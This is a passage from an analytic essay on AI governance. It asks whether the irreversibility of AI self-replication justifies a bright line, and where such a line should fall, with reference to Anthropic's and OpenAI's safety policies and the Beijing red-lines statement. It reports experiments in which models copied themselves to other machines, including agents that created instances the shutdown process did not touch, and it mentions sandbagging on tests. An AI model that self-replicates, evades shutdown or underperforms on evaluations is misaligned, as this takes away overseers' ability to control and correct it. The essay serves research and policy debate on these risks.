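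*There is no core to precaution* (2009) challenges Gardiner more directly. It uses practices from navigation to argue that no single rule captures precaution, and that people cannot rank these practices from weak to strong. If so, a failure to meet Gardiner's conditions does not show that precaution is unreasonable. A developer may still have good reasons to keep a model's weights encrypted, test the shutdown system and offer the model to a few users first, because each measure has its own justification and does not depend on a general principle.

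### Does precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong precautionary principle is "literally paralyzing". Every course of action, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a rule against taking even unproven risks forbids them all. The objection is strong in the case of AI. Publishing a model's weights might lead to an outbreak of self-copying AI that nobody can reverse. Forbidding publication might leave defenders without tools to fight such an outbreak, or concentrate power in the companies that keep their weights secret. Neither the developer nor the government can prove that its preferred choice is safe.

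People escape this paralysis in practice by ignoring some of the risks, usually those of the option they already favour. A ban seems cautious to someone who thinks mainly about rogue agents but reckless to someone who thinks mainly about state power. To remedy this, the philosopher Daniel Steel has proposed applying the same standard to the precaution as to the danger. If a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe is enough to forbid a release, it is also enough to forbid a countermeasure with the same chance of an equally bad catastrophe.

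Many options still pass this test. Requiring records of large chip sales does not plausibly risk a catastrophe, and neither does delaying a release for a few months while testers examine the model. Both pass even if a very low probability of disaster is enough to justify action, but a worldwide shutdown of the internet might not. Precaution of this kind therefore rules out some responses to self-copying as well as some releases.

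The option-value calculation avoids the charge differently, because it never treats uncertainty alone as a reason to stop. It weighs the cost of delay against the chance of avoiding a loss, and the result can favour either acting now or waiting. Its weakness is that it needs numbers. Where nobody has reliable ones, a government can still ask which numbers would change its decision and whether those are plausible. To change its decision in the worked example, the government would need to believe that the chance of a bad result was below 5 per cent, or that a recall costing 60 would work more than 80 per cent of the time.

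### Keeping restraint possible

Barnett applies the idea of an option to governments rather than individual releases. He defines the option as the ability to impose sufficient restrictions if major governments come to believe that further frontier development poses unacceptable risks. A government may think such restrictions unjustified today and still want to be able to impose them later. Releasing a catastrophically dangerous model that can maintain itself is one event that could end this option, because governments would have to control every machine able to run it.

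Barnett recommends that governments act now to track existing AI chips, keep the manufacture of new ones concentrated among a few suppliers, and fund research into ways of monitoring what chips are doing. Developers would have to report capabilities and incidents, and governments would protect employees who reported concealed dangers. Inspectors might work permanently at AI companies, as they do at American nuclear plants. Barnett stresses that none of these measures would halt development.

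His case for beginning early shows that the advice to "wait and learn" is ambiguous. In Arrow and Fisher's example, waiting means leaving the land as it is. A government that waits for better evidence about AI usually lets development continue, while chips spread to more owners and training methods improve. It may be losing options that it believes it is keeping. Sunstein makes the same point about climate change, preferring "act, then learn" because greenhouse gases accumulate while people do research.

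The argument is persuasive up to a point, but Barnett gives no estimate to support his claim that the measures would impose "relatively small costs today." Some of the costs would fall on those with little say in the decision, such as small firms that could no longer buy chips directly and countries that could not develop their own chip industry. The costs would also recur every year, so a government would need to decide how long to keep paying them.

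The option is also worth little if governments would not use it. They would have to learn of the danger in time, agree to act and make the restrictions hold. If each step independently had a 70 per cent chance of success, all three would succeed about a third of the time. In the worked example, waiting would then be worth about 32, and permitting now would be better. The growing dependence on AI and the lobbying that Barnett expects would make governments even less likely to use the option.

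Some attempts to preserve the option to act later could reduce the time it remains available. Barnett warns that states expecting a future ban might stockpile chips so that they could continue the banned work in secret. A public plan to control chips in five years would give them that long to stockpile. Measures that mainly produce information, such as mandatory reports on what new models can do, give states less reason to hoard chips. They also make governments more likely to learn of a danger in time to act, and the other measures would have little value without that warning.

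## Whether irreversibility justifies a bright line, and where to draw it

The option-value calculation applies to one release at a time, and sometimes the result favours going ahead. A bright line forbids the release even then. Anyone defending a bright line has to show that judging each case on its merits would lead to worse mistakes than following the same rule every time.

In the previous section's example, a good model was worth 60 in all, a bad one lost a net 190, and nine in ten were good. Suppose a government considers many such models, permits every good one and mistakenly permits a fraction *e* of the bad ones. On average, each proposal is then worth

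0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × *e* × 190 = 54 − 19*e*

A permanent ban has a value of zero, so judging each case is better even if the government permits every bad model. If a bad model would instead cause a loss of 20,000, the average becomes 54 − 1,999*e*, and the ban is better once the government permits more than about one in 37 bad models. A bright line is therefore justified only if the possible loss is enormous and there is reason to expect bad judgement. Irreversibility can make the loss larger, but it is not a reason to expect bad judgement.

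### Why people might judge badly

The people who decide whether to release a model usually gain from releasing it, and a rival may be close behind them. They may also change rules that become inconvenient. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its main safety document as its models approached or crossed limits it had set in advance, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI said it was tightening its standards, and it had paused some training. But a company that can tighten its own limits can also loosen them, so a line protects against these incentives only if someone outside the company enforces it.

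Danger can also build up through steps that each look small. Suppose a developer accepts any step with less than a 5 per cent chance of disaster, and takes ten steps that each carry an independent 2 per cent chance. The developer never breaks its rule, yet the combined chance of disaster is about 18 per cent. Work on self-copying could proceed like this, from two containers on one server to rented machines in several countries, and then to a customer's network with the customer's permission. Each step goes only a little further than the last, so the developer has no obvious point at which to stop unless it chose one in advance.

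A clear rule is also easier to verify. An inspector can check whether a company published a file, but can hardly check whether it weighed the risks properly. Barnett proposes such a rule for training, under which states would prohibit runs above a fixed amount of computation and monitor large groups of chips to confirm that nobody exceeded it. But computation is only a proxy for danger, and better training methods would allow developers to build increasingly capable models without exceeding the limit. To keep excluding the same abilities, governments would have to cut the limit within two years to a ninth of its original level at the slowest rate of improvement he cites (a factor of 3 a year), or to 1/3,600 at the fastest (a factor of 60 a year).

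### What a rigid rule costs

Any rule simple enough to verify will forbid some harmless acts and permit some dangerous ones. Developers can also comply with it while defeating its purpose. If a restriction applies once a model passes 50 per cent of a set of tasks, a developer has a reason to stop at 49 per cent, or to test the model with a harness that lowers its score.

Anthropic says it moved away from fixed rules partly because they were too rigid. In the list of past changes at the end of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company explains that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warrants. It also came to regard fixed lists of safeguards for future models as "overly rigid". These are fair objections to a detailed rulebook, but they have less force against a single prohibition on an extreme act, which needs fewer technical details and so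 goes out of date more slowly.

A line drawn too late may let people feel safe until the copies are already out of reach, while one drawn too early forbids useful work and may lead people to ignore it. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing, proposed that AI systems should be unable to copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". The Fudan researchers later found that 11 of 32 open-weight models could copy themselves. Developers had already published all of them, so about a third of the tested models were past the proposed line before anyone measured the ability.

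### Five places to draw the line

The Beijing scientists drew their line at having the capability to self-copy. That line comes early, while a developer can still keep the weights private, but nobody can see the capability without testing for it. A model that has it may still fail the test because of a poor harness, or because it performs worse in tests than in real use, which OpenAI lists as a separate danger called sandbagging. A ban on the capability would also be very broad. Developers could hardly keep this skill out of a model that is good at running computers, so they would have to stop making such models.

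A ban on testing whether models can replicate would forbid Palisade's study and AISI's tests of the separate skills involved. Irreversibility provides little reason for such a ban, because experimenters can undo the replication as long as they control all the machines. Outsiders would also struggle to detect secret tests. And without tests, nobody could enforce any rule that depends on what a model can do.

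One place to draw the line is at releasing the weights of a capable model. A release is public and has a date and an identifiable publisher. Nobody can withdraw a popular file afterwards, even if no agent is running yet. A ban would forbid developers to publish such models but let them offer hosted access. Somebody would still have to test which models are capable, and the tests could miss some. If they miss one capable model in ten and developers submit ten capable models, there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one gets through. A model that is harmless on release may also become capable later, when somebody writes a better harness for it.

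One option is to draw the line at unauthorised copying attempts. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives "unauthorized self-replication" as an example of a behavioural red line, one that applies to what a system does. If people stop the attempt, the situation is still reversible. A developer can often see an attempt on its own monitored servers, but most computers running open-weight models are not monitored. The rule has to bind people, since nobody can fine or imprison a model. It could require developers to block such attempts, shut down the agent and report what happened. It would need an exception for tests that invite the behaviour, or companies would have a reason to stop running them.

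A bright line at the first copy outside the developer's control comes too late for prevention. Investigators might still remove the copy if it is on one rented machine and they find it before it moves, but they may not learn of it for days. Hardly any developer would choose to cross this line, so a ban would change few decisions. The line is more useful as a trigger for an emergency plan that governments and companies have agreed on beforehand. For an open-weight model the line is meaningless, because the first download already crosses it.

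| Line | Can anyone see somebody cross it? | Can people still reverse the situation? | What a ban would forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having the capability | Only through tests, which can miss it | Yes, while the weights stay private | Making most models that are good at running computers |
| Testing it | Only if the tester reports it | Yes, if the tester controls the machines | Experiments on replication, including defensive ones |
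| Releasing the weights of a capable model | Yes | Not for the weights, though no agent need be running | Publishing such models, but not hosting them |
| An unauthorised copying attempt | Often on monitored servers, rarely elsewhere | Yes, if somebody stops it | Running agents without controls against it |
| The first copy outside the developer's control | Often late, if at all | Perhaps, if it has not moved on | Few things that a developer would choose to do |

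Irreversibility gives the most support to a line at release. Release is the last point at which one identifiable party can decide not to proceed, and outsiders can check what that party did. The prohibition would have to be narrow, because most models that can copy themselves cannot do catastrophic harm. It could cover models that can both maintain themselves and cause a catastrophe, with a margin for capabilities that better harnesses might add. An unauthorised attempt at self-copying should instead trigger an automatic duty to stop and report, because a false alarm would lose the developer a few hours' work rather than a whole product.

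A ban on releasing dangerous models would not stop someone from stealing the weights, so these models would also need strong security from the day they finish training. Barnett would draw the line earlier, before anyone trains such a model, because no developer could later prove that it had deleted every copy. This is safer but harder to apply, since, as he points out, nobody knows before training a model what it will be able to do.

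### Defensive research and ordinary server scaling

Palisade's work is a hard case for any of these rules. Air and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments and published their prompts, set-up scripts and records of what the agents did. Security teams can use this material to test whether they would notice such an agent. A criminal could also use it as a starting point for a worm, and the Toronto group withheld much of its own design because of this risk. But Palisade's experiments used deliberately easy targets, so the material gives little help against a well-defended company.

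A ban on unauthorised copying would permit both projects, because the researchers attacked only machines they had set up for the purpose, but a ban on testing would forbid them. A rule allowing replication tests only on sealed networks is harder to judge. It would be a sensible precaution, but it would have ruled out Palisade's chain across four countries, whose machines reached one another through public internet addresses. The researchers ran that chain to show that the result did not depend on a sealed laboratory, which they could not have shown inside one. A regulator would have to decide whether that evidence was worth the small chance of losing control of a copy.

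Ordinary server management poses a different problem for a bright line at self-copying. When more people use a chatbot, the company starts extra instances of the model on more machines, usually with simple automatic software. If an AI agent running on the same model did this job instead, it would meet the definition of self-replication in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. That definition requires a system to create, on its own, a separate working copy of itself on a device it has access to, and does not mention permission. But the copying would be reversible, because the company owns the machines and can switch them off.

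The Beijing wording is hard to apply here too. If "explicit human approval" means a person must approve each new copy, the company could not let the agent do the job. If one general instruction is enough, telling an agent to keep a service running could count as approval for any number of copies anywhere. In the Shanghai experiment, agents with such an instruction created new groups of instances that the shutdown process did not affect, and people could reasonably disagree over whether the agents had permission. A workable rule would require the approval to name the machines, set a maximum number of copies and expire on a fixed date. Any copy beyond those limits would be unauthorised, whatever the agent was trying to achieve.

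### Thresholds that nobody can locate

All these lines are substitutes for the one that matters, the point after which people can no longer recover. Barnett writes that there are no clear "points of no return" and that, for example, nobody knows how many chips in unknown hands would be too many, or how to measure whether a particular system could set off catastrophically dangerous development on its own.

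An unknown threshold makes it harder for governments to cooperate. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this in an experiment on climate negotiations, published in 2012. Groups of players could pay into a common fund, and everyone lost money if the fund fell short of a threshold. When the players knew the threshold, most groups raised enough. They also did well when they knew the threshold but not exactly how much they would lose. When they knew only the range the threshold fell in, cooperation collapsed.

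An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose ten countries must together contribute 100 units to avoid a disaster in which each would lose 20, and each is about to give 10. A country that held back one unit would save 1 but cause the disaster and lose 20, so it contributes its full share. Now suppose the amount needed is equally likely to be anything from 50 to 150. Holding back one unit still saves 1, but it raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, an average loss of 0.2 for that country, so each country gains by contributing less.

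In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg varied how uncertain the threshold was. Groups often avoided the loss when the range of possible thresholds was narrow but almost always failed when it was wide. Research that narrows the range could therefore help governments cooperate even if it never finds the exact threshold. For self-copying, the most useful measurements would be how fast copies spread and how fast people can remove them.

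An agreed line can restore the incentive for restraint that uncertainty removes, even though it can't show where the real threshold is. A developer that publishes one more capable model may reason that this release probably won't be the one that crosses the threshold. If publication is sure to bring a penalty, that reasoning no longer helps. IDAIS suggested giving countries access to global markets only if an international audit found that their laws met agreed standards. Cooperation collapsed in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, where players could make promises but had no way to enforce them. That is a reason to doubt voluntary lines, but it is not evidence that an enforced line would fail. The players also had only small sums at stake, and governments that talk to each other for years may behave differently.

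### What the rules say now

The Beijing statement has no legal force, but under its scheme governments would register the most advanced models, and developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the red lines, for instance through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs. The replication clause also covers a system that creates new AI systems of similar or greater ability, so it would apply to a model that trains its successor as well as to one that copies its own file.

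AI companies have moved away from a bright line. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, made early signs of autonomous replication a trigger for "ASL-3", a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft of the weights. According to a critic in the discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model would reach the trigger if it passed at least half of a set of tasks. In October 2024 the company replaced the trigger with a "checkpoint" that led to further evaluation and faster preparation. It said it had set the original threshold so that it would have one in place while it learned more, and that it no longer thought replication at that level required ASL-3.

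The new checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic mentioned autonomous replication only as an example of another ability that might deserve similar attention. A critic in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected that the policy otherwise did not address a model copying itself out of the company, and had replaced the earlier aim of "containment" with ordinary security against theft.

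The critic in the discussion of the October 2024 update asked why Anthropic had replaced replication with a far more dangerous trigger, the ability to do AI research. The critic also objected that a chief executive with every incentive to release models would now judge whether a model had reached a threshold. Another commenter replied that the old policy had not fully specified its tests either, and that the chief executive could only approve or reject a case that staff had already made. The critic withdrew those two points but still held that the new conditions were less objective. That complaint is sound, because outsiders can check a 50 per cent pass mark more easily than a company's overall judgement.

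Air and colleagues report that the third version of the policy, in February 2026, dropped replication from the ASL-3 thresholds entirely. Explaining the rewrite as a whole, Anthropic (2026) said that capability levels set in advance had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove it was high. Slower studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. Anthropic also argued that one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone, and that the least careful developers would set the pace if careful ones paused while others continued.

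These are serious difficulties for any line based on capability, but Anthropic introduced the new policy at an awkward time, in the same month it released Claude Opus 4.6, which made working copies of another model in 81 per cent of Palisade's runs without refusals. The change probably had little practical effect, because Anthropic had applied ASL-3 protections to its relevant models since May 2025 and customers cannot download its weights. The new policy still addresses irreversibility in one of its thresholds, which covers AI systems that could carry out sabotage that "irreversibly" raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic adds that irreversible sabotage would generally mean unnoticed sabotage, which puts the emphasis on detection.

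OpenAI's earlier rules treated self-replication as a critical risk. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved autonomous replication and adaptation to a "Research Category", which OpenAI studies but does not use to decide on releases. To return to the main list, a capability must create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Irreversibility is therefore neither sufficient nor strictly necessary. OpenAI said its account of how replication would lead to severe harm was not yet mature enough.

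OpenAI's definition of replication is also narrow, because it excludes cases that depend on abilities in the main list, such as cyberattack. An agent that spreads by breaking into computers, as Palisade's did, would come under the cybersecurity rules instead. Those rules are strict, but they measure how well a model attacks and do not cover whether anyone could remove the copies afterwards.

Fortune (2025) reported divided reactions to OpenAI's change, with some experts praising its clearer categories and its attention to emerging threats such as replication. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the research categories. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) strongly disliked the demotion and thought the claim of immaturity plainly wrong, because AISI's new benchmark showed that models were close to replicating. Palisade has since tested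 the whole process in one task, which strengthens his objection on measurement but does little for it on severity, since no experiment has shown how copying alone would cause harm on the scale that OpenAI requires.

Binding law does not yet draw a bright line against self-copying. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act require developers of the most advanced models to publish or maintain plans for managing severe risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's Californian and European obligations, counts the inability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model" as a loss of control. The preamble to the European act mentions the risk of models making copies of themselves, but a preamble only explains a law and imposes no duties. These laws may require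 a developer to assess the danger of replication and describe its precautions, but none of them forbids training, testing or publishing a model simply because it can copy itself.

Computer-crime laws already cover some of the worst cases. In 1990 an American jury convicted the man who had released the Morris worm two years earlier. A person who deliberately sent a self-copying AI agent into other people's machines could face similar charges. These laws depend on whether the machines' owners gave permission, so they would not apply to a developer that published the weights and left others to launch the agent.
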